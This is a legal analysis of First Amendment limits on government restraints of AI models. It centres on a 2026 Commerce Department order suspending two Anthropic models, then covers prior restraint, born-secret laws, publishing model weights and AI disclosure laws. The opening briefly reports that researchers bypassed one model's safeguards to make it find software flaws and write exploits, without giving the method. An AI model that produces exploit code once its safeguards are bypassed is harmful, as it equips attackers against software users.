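An export office issued the first federal order that took a leading AI model off the market. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide, with safeguards that blocked certain requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them.

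On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026) and covered foreign citizens inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models.

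He did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. Many automated requests reach a model through another company's software, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that compliance also means tracing who is behind them. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, which later represented a customer suing over the order. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his access ended at 9:59 that evening, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

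*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

The department relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable restricted. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and access to Fable began to return the next day. Anthropic had improved its filters and promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,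 Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, without stating criteria or offering a hearing.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. The law firm found no precedent for using that regulation to control every foreign person in the world.

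The harder question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives only answers and the weights stay on the company's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export control, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access. The government would likely reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can also reverse-engineer object code, though with difficulty, and the regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein thinks it is arguable that some individual answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack,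 are themselves controlled technology. This narrower theory gives less support to an order covering every answer the models might produce.

If using a model involves speech, the order was a prior restraint with almost none of the safeguards. It set no deadline, gave no standard for granting a licence, and left Anthropic to challenge it or negotiate. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick who would decide whether to restore access, by what criteria and when. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of the export office later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law required none.

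The government could argue that it needed to act first and examine the evidence later. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, presents this as the conservative approach if foreigners might gain access to dangerous cyber abilities. *Freedman* allows a short restraint while a court decides, but only to preserve the status quo. In June, customers had already been using Fable for three days, so the status quo was that they had access, and the government never went to court. A judge would probably have forgiven a few days' delay if evidence of a serious attack had been fresh and strong, but eighteen days without a hearing would be much harder to excuse.

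The government would rely on *TikTok v. Garland* for deference on national security. In that case, Congress had passed the TikTok act after years of investigation, given the company months to find a buyer, and left a public record that the Supreme Court could review. The justices said they had not relied on the classified evidence. Lutnick, by contrast, acted by letter, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. The Commerce Department's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok under emergency economic powers, without a new statute, is a closer match. Federal judges blocked that ban largely because Congress had excluded "informational materials" from those powers. The export act contains no identical exclusion, though the export regulations exempt much published software.

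Even an order limited to foreigners would affect American speakers and listeners. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, but foreign residents of the United States do, and Americans have some right to hear from foreigners abroad. The government could argue that Anthropic, not Lutnick, cut off American users. A court might give that argument little weight if officials knew that the company could not separate American users from foreign ones in 90 minutes.

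### Who could sue

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23. Its programmers include Canadians working in Canada, and it told the court that losing Fable threatened its existence, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued mainly that the department had exceeded its statutory powers, and also that the models were informational materials. It dropped the suit once access returned, so no judge ruled on its arguments.

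About two weeks after the order, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called for suits based directly on the First Amendment. *The Once and Future Fable 5* quotes him asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the AI companies could bring such a case. He wanted lawyers to go beyond the slogan that code is speech.

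Legion would have been an awkward plaintiff for that purpose, because it complained of lost business and the employees it named were foreigners abroad. An American novelist halfway through writing a book with Fable, or a newspaper using it to analyse leaked documents, would have had a better claim. The government would have replied that both could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available. That reply is stronger against the novelist than against a newspaper whose work depended on something only Fable could do.

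Ball also answered people in AI safety who fear that such suits would make all regulation impossible. He thinks the First Amendment would mainly limit detailed rules on how models behave, and he prefers to regulate the companies that build them. *The Once and Future Fable 5* warns that a broad victory could backfire, because if courts protected every use of a model, the government would try to stop companies from training powerful models or stop people from getting them. This is a political prediction, but free-speech advocates do have to choose whether to seek such broad protection, since the government may find it easier to defend rules on training than rules on use as regulations of conduct.

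A First Amendment retaliation claim doesn't depend on whether models are speech. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the label was punishment for the company's public stand, and a federal judge has since ruled for Anthropic on that ground. To show retaliation in a suit over the June order, Anthropic could have noted that officials had no reported plans to restrict comparable models and that the Defense Secretary celebrated the order. But the Amazon report would have given the government an independent reason for acting, making retaliation harder to prove.

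Informal pressure can also amount to a restraint. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models and set up voluntary testing. Later in June, OpenAI released its next models to approved customers first, at the government's request. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them for their cooperation and mentioned prosecution. The request to OpenAI, made soon after a competitor lost its best product, looks similar if models are speech. But the companies seem to prefer negotiating to suing, and a court would need evidence that officials had made a threat.

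### A statute in place of letters

Congress could supply what the June order lacked. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. In July two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let a federal cybersecurity agency order frontier developers to install a way to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop that opposes the bill. A duty to install the switch resembles a rule that factories must have fire alarms. An order to use it on a public chatbot would raise the same questions as the June letter, and the bill would need standards and quick court review for such orders.

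Two developments make definite standards more important. The executive order of June 2 directed security officials to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models are "covered". A developer cannot plan for a secret test and can hardly show a judge that officials have misapplied it. In the same month the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will. An AI licensing commission therefore could not be independent of the White House, and a challenger could argue that vague criteria would let a president favour the companies he likes.

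### Asking courts to halt development

Some plaintiffs are asking courts to restrict the development of new AI models, which Congress has not done. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. On November 12 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued five AI companies in San Francisco under California's law on unfair business practices. They want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

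The First Amendment applies to these cases even when the plaintiffs are private, because a court order is an act of government. If developing a model is conduct, the judge can treat the request like a request to close a polluting factory. If it is speech, an order that forbids publication in advance is a classic prior restraint, and the plaintiffs would have to show that direct, immediate and irreparable damage will follow. A content-neutral order faces a less strict test under *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about abortion protesters, but it still cannot burden more speech than necessary.

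A suit is fairer to the developer than the June letter was in one respect, because the nonprofits suing have to prove their case in court and the company can answer before a judge restrains it. The nonprofits also have better evidence than Mark and Scher had in September 2025, when the two wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The nonprofits cite the break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' own warnings that their technology could kill everyone. A company that has published such warnings will find it awkward to call the danger fanciful. But a computer intrusion is far less severe than mass death, and an undated forecast of catastrophe does not show that the damage is immediate.

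The nonprofits' proposed order is neutral about subject and viewpoint, since it refers only to general capability, but it is poorly tailored to the danger. Each company would have to stop at its own current level, so the leader could keep selling a model that its rivals were forbidden to match, even though a second model of the same ability adds much less danger than the first. The order would also stop a company from making its model better at translation or spotting tumours. Enforcing it would require deciding whether a new model that is better at mathematics but worse at writing counts as "more capable".

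Florida's request would in effect create a licence by court order. The judge would have to choose the overseer, decide what it should look for and let OpenAI appeal against the overseer's decisions, with no statute as a guide. The remedy also has little to do with the state's complaint about false statements, which the judge could address directly by ordering OpenAI to stop making them. After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge could treat the pause as a reason to wait, though OpenAI is free to end it.

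The eight states ask that OpenAI not develop self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. That standard would give a judge about as much guidance as Birmingham's commissioners had, because people disagree about human values and a political opinion can easily be described as a human value. Engineers use "alignment" more narrowly to mean that a system does what its developers intend, but they have no agreed test for it. A judge who found that OpenAI had been careless with its agents could, with less First Amendment risk, order it to keep its test machines off the public internet until an outside expert had checked their isolation. OpenAI could still train new models and publish their output under that order.

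## Restrictions on publishing weights and research

A developer may want to publish a model's weights, its training code, or a paper explaining how it trained the model. A government worried about the model might try to block publication of any of these, and the First Amendment objection would differ for each.

Research papers have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection, followed closely by training code that engineers publish for their colleagues. Model weights have the weakest claim. Researchers write papers for other people, and a paper has no effect until somebody reads it, understands it and decides to act. A ban on papers about one training method would also restrict speech because of its subject, so courts would normally apply strict scrutiny.

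The government's reasons for secrecy are generally stronger where First Amendment protection is weaker. Someone who downloads the weights of a dangerous model can use it the same day. Someone who downloads the training code still needs data and many chips, and a reader of the paper must also write the code. But a rival laboratory that already has data and chips may gain more from the paper, since a better method would improve every later model it trains. A government that fears such rivals therefore has a reason to suppress research papers, which the First Amendment protects most.

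### Near and the Pentagon Papers

The modern rule against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's Minneapolis newspaper had accused local officials of protecting gangsters, and a state judge shut it down under a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. It accepted that the government might stop a publication in exceptional cases, such as one revealing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

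In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, six to three. Its short unsigned opinion said only that the government had not met its heavy burden, and all nine justices wrote separately. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, wrote the test that lawyers now cite, under which a court may block publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". This was the view of two justices, though the newspapers could not have won without their votes, and Mark and Scher treat it as the Court's own test.

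Justices White and Marshall also stressed that Congress had not authorised the order, so a government enforcing an AI secrecy statute would start from a stronger position than the Nixon administration did.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

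In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner, and he compared this to publishing troop movements in wartime. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". He gave great weight to the "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct the mistake, while wrongly allowing publication might help to bring about a nuclear war.

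This reasoning does not fit the standard Warren said the government had met. He found only that the article "could possibly" help another country, not that it would surely cause immediate damage. His argument about risk also gives little weight to probability, so a government could use it against any publication it linked to a large enough disaster. An AI regulator could say that almost any paper on training methods might bring a dangerous model closer.

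Warren's order was narrower than his reasoning, leaving the magazine free to publish everything except the technical passages. He saw no reason why the public needed those passages to debate nuclear policy, but Morland and his editor thought the details supported their argument that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. The order barred disclosure of any information in the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as secret under the Atomic Energy Act, according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia entry on the case.

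In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports, which were then on the open shelves of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three key concepts in Morland's article. Warren refused, in a second opinion also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign agents had seen them. He dismissed newspaper and magazine accounts of the design as speculation.

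The government dropped the case in September, while an appeal was pending, after the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed a letter containing much of the same information. *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ruled on the injunction, so other judges need not follow Warren's decision.

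### Information that is secret from its creation

Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy, unless officials have released it. Ordinarily a document is secret only if an official decides it is, but under this act an idea about bomb design is secret as soon as someone has it, even a physicist working at home who has never seen a government file. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

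James Goodale, who had been the *New York Times*'s lawyer in the Pentagon Papers dispute, wrote about the theory in *Born Classified* (1979) while the magazine's case was under way. He pointed out that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information, only that it met the act's definition and that the publisher had the required knowledge. Disclosure is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that the disclosure will do so. The historian Peter Galison describes the act as one step in a long expansion of American secrecy law, from troop positions to an entire field of the physical sciences.

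Warren's opinions are the only ones that directly address the First Amendment problem. Mark and Scher explain that it rarely reaches a judge because a prosecutor who charges someone with publishing a nuclear secret may have to confirm in court that the secret is genuine, and may reveal more of it. Officials therefore handle many leaks internally, and prosecutors often use the Espionage Act instead, even when the leaked papers include nuclear data.

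The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret, has a similar history. A 1980 report to the U.S. Congress found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or tested the act against the First Amendment. The long survival of these laws is therefore weak evidence that they are constitutional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that *Progressive* might have given the Supreme Court a chance to decide the question. The treaty it proposes would prohibit some AI research, so its supporters have a direct interest in the answer.

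### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher think the Atomic Energy Act offers Congress a ready precedent for keeping sensitive AI research secret. They note that a classification label alone does not stop a newspaper from publishing, as the Pentagon Papers showed, so the government has to enforce it. They concede that enforcement against a publisher may be a classic prior restraint, which would need hard evidence to meet Stewart's standard. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known in 1979, but Mark and Scher had no comparable demonstration for AI. They also found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

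They conclude that a classification statute must include provisions that justify such a restraint. Statutory findings would help, but Congress cannot meet the standard by declaring that every paper in a category meets it. Warren made findings about one article and three concepts, and asked whether other publications already explained them. An AI agency would need to show that a particular paper described a method that rivals did not have, and that the method would soon lead to a particular harm. Researchers often reach similar ideas at about the same time, so it would be hard to prove that rivals lacked the method, and they might develop it within weeks.

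The nuclear comparison also fails because many more people can work on AI. Mark and Scher acknowledge that a bomb requires materials most people cannot get, while anyone with a personal computer can begin AI development at home. They infer that the government could hardly monitor compliance without a strong classification system. But because so many people can do this work, classification would burden speech much more than it does for nuclear research. A rule covering "all data" on advanced AI would apply to thousands of academics and hobbyists, including many who study how to make models safer. Congress could limit the rule to methods that sharply reduce the computing power needed for training, but those methods also have ordinary uses, such as building better translation systems.

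Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms but not weights. On that view, classifying research would restrict what is best protected, and a legislature that wanted its law to survive a First Amendment challenge would start with the weights.

The government can reduce publication without forbidding it, by classifying work done in its own laboratories or by asking for details to be withheld. In 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The journals delayed publication, the board later supported releasing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. A genuine request does not violate the First Amendment. A grant condition that made researchers submit unclassified papers for approval would be less clearly constitutional.

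In *The First Amendment and the End of the World* (2007), Stewart Harris recommends a statute limited to "catastrophically dangerous information". Officials would need a warrant before seizing anything, and a court would quickly review the seizure afterwards. This procedure has much stronger safeguards than an order that lets a cabinet secretary choose which passages to suppress. But it is hard to define which information is catastrophically dangerous, particularly for AI methods that are useful for almost everything.

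### Bloomfield's work on biological data

Doni Bloomfield, the Fordham law professor who joined Salib and Rozenshtein in defending SB 1047, has also co-written a narrower proposal. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes limits on the biological data from which a model could learn to design dangerous viruses. It cites tests on Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and it did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, it improved at several such tasks, including predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

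The proposal sorts data into five levels. The lowest contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers measurements showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known strains. Approved scientists would run their code at a secure computing facility and leave with checked results but not the data. The limits would apply only to newly created data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

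Bloomfield and colleagues say that governments should be wary of restricting access to data, partly because of "the importance of free expression". Their plan would be easier to defend than a ban on research papers, since a virologist could still publish her conclusions. But if the government barred her from publishing a table of mutations she had measured herself, it would be stopping her from telling other scientists what she found, and a judge would probably treat that as a content-based restriction on speech. Fordham University reports that an earlier version of the idea, published in *Science*, borrows from rules protecting the genetic privacy of research subjects. Those rules are a useful model for managing access, but they protect the privacy of people who gave their data in confidence, a reason that doesn't apply to data about viruses.

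The evidence behind the levels is also provisional. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important for dangerous abilities, but they acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If such models became common, the restrictions would burden scientists without achieving much. Still, they argue that controlling the data needed to retrain a model for harm would make it less dangerous to release models openly. A developer challenging a ban on publishing weights could cite these data controls as a less restrictive alternative.

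Bloomfield has also written a history of how the government restricts private technical knowledge. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette reviewed the draft for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship. She explains that Congress allowed broad censorship during the world wars, but that officials dropped those wider controls during the Cold War and concentrated on patents and trade secrets. Ouellette asks whether this narrower focus is enough to prevent First Amendment harm. The change helps explain why American export rules treat secret and published files so differently.

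### Export controls and published information

Commerce Department export rules cover technical knowledge and software as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. But the rules exempt "published" information, which its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A paper in a library, a talk at an open conference and a file on a public website can all qualify. Another exemption covers basic and applied research that scientists intend to publish.

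Under export controls, a professor may post a new method online, where foreign militaries can read it, while a company may need a licence to send an unpublished version to one foreign engineer. This looks odd as security policy, but it keeps most of the rules from restricting public discussion. The rules still cover some published material. Published encryption software can require a notice to the government, and since 2020, files that a machine can use directly to make a gun have remained controlled even after someone posts them. Officials could try to write a similar exception for model weights.

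The State Department runs a separate system for military technology, and in 2015 it took the position that people need its approval before publishing controlled technical data. The law firm Stagg, P.C. (2017) told the Supreme Court that lower courts had refused to suspend the licensing scheme without deciding whether the firm's First Amendment claim was likely to succeed. A federal appeals court had done much the same in 2016, in Defense Distributed's lawsuit against the State Department over the company's gun files. The judges gave weight to the permanent availability of any files posted during the lawsuit. Courts have thus let the government restrict publication for years while leaving the constitutional question open.

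Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. That would matter in a First Amendment case, because the government has to show that a restriction on speech serves its purpose.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the first export control written specifically for model weights, as part of a larger rule on the spread of AI technology that also limited chip exports. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer had not published) if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies.

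The rule did not cover open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would have served little purpose when anyone could download a stronger model. This design avoided the hardest First Amendment question, because a company that wants to keep its weights secret has little basis for claiming that the government is stopping it from publishing them. It also meant that a developer could escape the control by publishing its weights.

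The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic concerned two closed models, and the department withdrew it within weeks.

No federal statute specifically forbids an American developer to publish a model's weights, and weights that anyone can download and share generally fall within the export exemption for published information. The exemption is less certain if the developer screens who may download the weights or forbids them to pass the file on. It is also unclear how the exemption would apply if, before release, officials sent the developer a letter requiring a licence to export its still-secret weights. The developer could argue that publishing the weights exempts them from the export rules. The government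 would answer that a licence requirement is pointless if the company can escape it by giving the file to everyone. No court has resolved that dispute.

### An order against a model already abroad

Suppose an American company posts the weights of a new model online. Three days later, government scientists find that the model gives detailed, accurate help with making a virus more contagious. By then people in thirty countries have downloaded the file, and websites in several of those countries offer identical copies. The government asks a federal judge to order the company to take its copy down and never post it again.

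Even if weights are not speech, the government could lose, because it still needs a law that authorises the order. A judge has no general power to forbid whatever officials find dangerous. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover biology, and the company would argue that the export rules no longer apply to a published file.

If Congress has authorised such orders by statute and the judge treats the posting as speech, the government must show under Stewart's test that the company's copy will surely cause immediate and irreparable damage. The company will reply that anyone who wants the model can get it elsewhere. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White similarly thought it "doubtful at best" that an order could prevent the damage, because so many people already had the documents.

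The government could cite Warren's refusal to lift his injunction, but its facts are much weaker here. Warren could not tell whether foreigners had seen the Los Alamos reports, and he thought the published accounts were vague. A copy of a weights file is exact, and download records show that it has left the country. The example is closer to the situation in September 1979, when the government abandoned its case.

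A better argument is that people who misuse a model may be less persistent than the foreign state Warren feared, which would have had the patience to search for a secret. A lone attacker might give up if the main download page disappeared, and someone without technical skill might not know which foreign copy to trust. The government would need evidence that this happens often enough to matter. It would also have to explain why a person capable of running a very large model and growing a virus could not find the weights on another website.

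The order would be easier to defend if the judge followed *Corley* and applied intermediate scrutiny on the ground that the government was targeting what the weights do. The trial judge in that case barred the defendants from posting the DVD program even though copies were all over the internet. He reasoned that people facing an order could otherwise defeat it by encouraging others to post the same thing. That reasoning is persuasive against a company that arranged the foreign copies itself, but less persuasive against one that published lawfully and learned of the danger three days later.

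Even if the government won an injunction, the order would normally bind only the company, its employees and people who knowingly act with them, not a student in Ohio who had already downloaded the file. The government would have to sue each new host it found or ask Congress for a general ban on possessing or sharing the file, which would raise First Amendment questions about far more people. It would have been much more likely to win an injunction before release, when it had the same test results and no copies were abroad.

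## Laws that compel developers to disclose information

A disclosure law lets a developer train and publish whatever it likes, provided that it discloses information about the result. Such a law raises a First Amendment question whether or not weights and outputs are speech, because the company's staff write the disclosure in ordinary language for human readers. A judge could agree with Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein that weights are almost never anyone's expression and still find that a report about those weights is the company's expression.

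The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make Jehovah's Witness children salute the flag at school. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it applied the same principle to compelled statements of fact. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell everyone they approached what share of the money they had collected in the past year had gone to the charities. The Court struck down the rule even though the figure was true, partly because opening with an unwelcome figure might end the conversation. It added that the state could require fundraisers to include the same figures in official filings and could publish them itself.

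Taken literally, that principle would endanger food labels and company accounts. Courts avoid this result by reviewing commercial speech more leniently.

### Two tests for commercial speech

Commercial speech, on its narrowest definition, is speech that only proposes a sale, such as a shop's price list. Courts also include some speech that does more than that. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's pamphlets on sexually transmitted disease as commercial because they were advertisements, referred to a product and served the company's financial interest.

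Most limits on commercial speech have to pass the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York's utility regulator had banned electricity companies from promoting the use of electricity during the fuel shortage of the 1970s, and kept the ban afterwards. The Supreme Court struck it down, using four questions:

1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, without being misleading? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
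2. Does the government have a substantial interest?
3. Does the rule directly advance that interest?
4. Is the rule no more extensive than necessary?

The ban failed on the last question because it also stopped companies from advertising devices that would save energy.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a more lenient standard for some disclosure requirements. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the duty to mention costs, holding that a state may require commercial speakers to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

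A state might require developers to publish the dates when they collected their training data. Under Zauderer, the state would only need a reasonable argument that buyers want to know how current a model is. Under Central Hudson, it would have to show that the dates help buyers and that it had not demanded more than it needed. If a court decided that the disclosure was not commercial speech, it would normally apply strict scrutiny, and the state would have to explain why it couldn't inform the public another way.

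Courts disagree about which test applies to disclosure requirements. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three approaches. Some courts use Zauderer for any factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosure, whatever the state's reason for requiring it, and reserve Central Hudson for laws that restrict speech. Others treat Zauderer as an exception to Central Hudson, or go straight to Central Hudson and stop there if the law passes that test. A few judges, and many of the businesses that sue, would confine Zauderer to advertising that might mislead. Under that view, the lenient Zauderer test would apply to almost no AI disclosure laws, because few of them correct misleading advertisements.

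### How courts narrowed the lenient test

The Supreme Court began to narrow *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which existed to discourage abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". California also required centres without a medical licence to say so in their advertising, in as many as thirteen languages. The Court struck down this requirement too, without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and the notice could drown out a centre's own message.

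The same opinion left alone long-accepted health and safety warnings and factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Most lawsuits since then have been about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers about carrying a phone in a pocket, because the warning did not make the shops take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels of the same court objected to cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagree about the risks. Experts also disagree about AI's risks, so a state that required a warning about them would face the same objection.

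Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 matter more for AI, because they concerned laws that made companies write reports rather than print a fixed warning. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, X challenged a California law that required social media platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and upheld the law, but the appeals judges held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. They accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. But they reasoned that a company would reveal its opinions on controversial political topics if it had to explain whether and how it moderated the state's chosen categories.

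In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The provision required businesses to assess whether a new online feature that children were likely to use might expose them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk, before offering the feature. The court reasoned that this made businesses "opine on" harmful content and in effect help the state censor it. Businesses had to give the assessments only to the attorney general, on request, and the law kept them confidential, so a company can have a compelled-speech claim even when only officials will read what it writes.

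Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may, without saying so, be warier of laws that make a company call its product harmful or undercut its own message than of laws that make it explain how the product works. That describes the cancer warnings well but fits *X Corp.* less neatly, since the platforms did not have to criticise themselves. The judges there objected that the state had chosen the categories, so even a platform giving a neutral answer would be taking a position on what counts as extremism. A law requiring a developer to report on "bias" in its model would have the same problem.

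### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, which are listed in the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

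The developer must disclose who owned or supplied the datasets, whether it bought or licensed them, and when it collected and first used them. It must also disclose the approximate number of data points, their types, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. Finally, it must explain how the data serve the system's intended purpose, whether and why it cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic (machine-generated) data.

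xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company has since merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and now calls itself SpaceXAI. In its request for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit, xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague to follow.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction against AB 2013, California's AI training data law, on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he found that the law made companies speak to the public rather than report to the government, so strict scrutiny applied unless the speech was commercial. He took that rule from *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a 2025 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an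 Oregon drug-pricing law that requires manufacturers to report to a state agency, which publishes whatever is not a trade secret.

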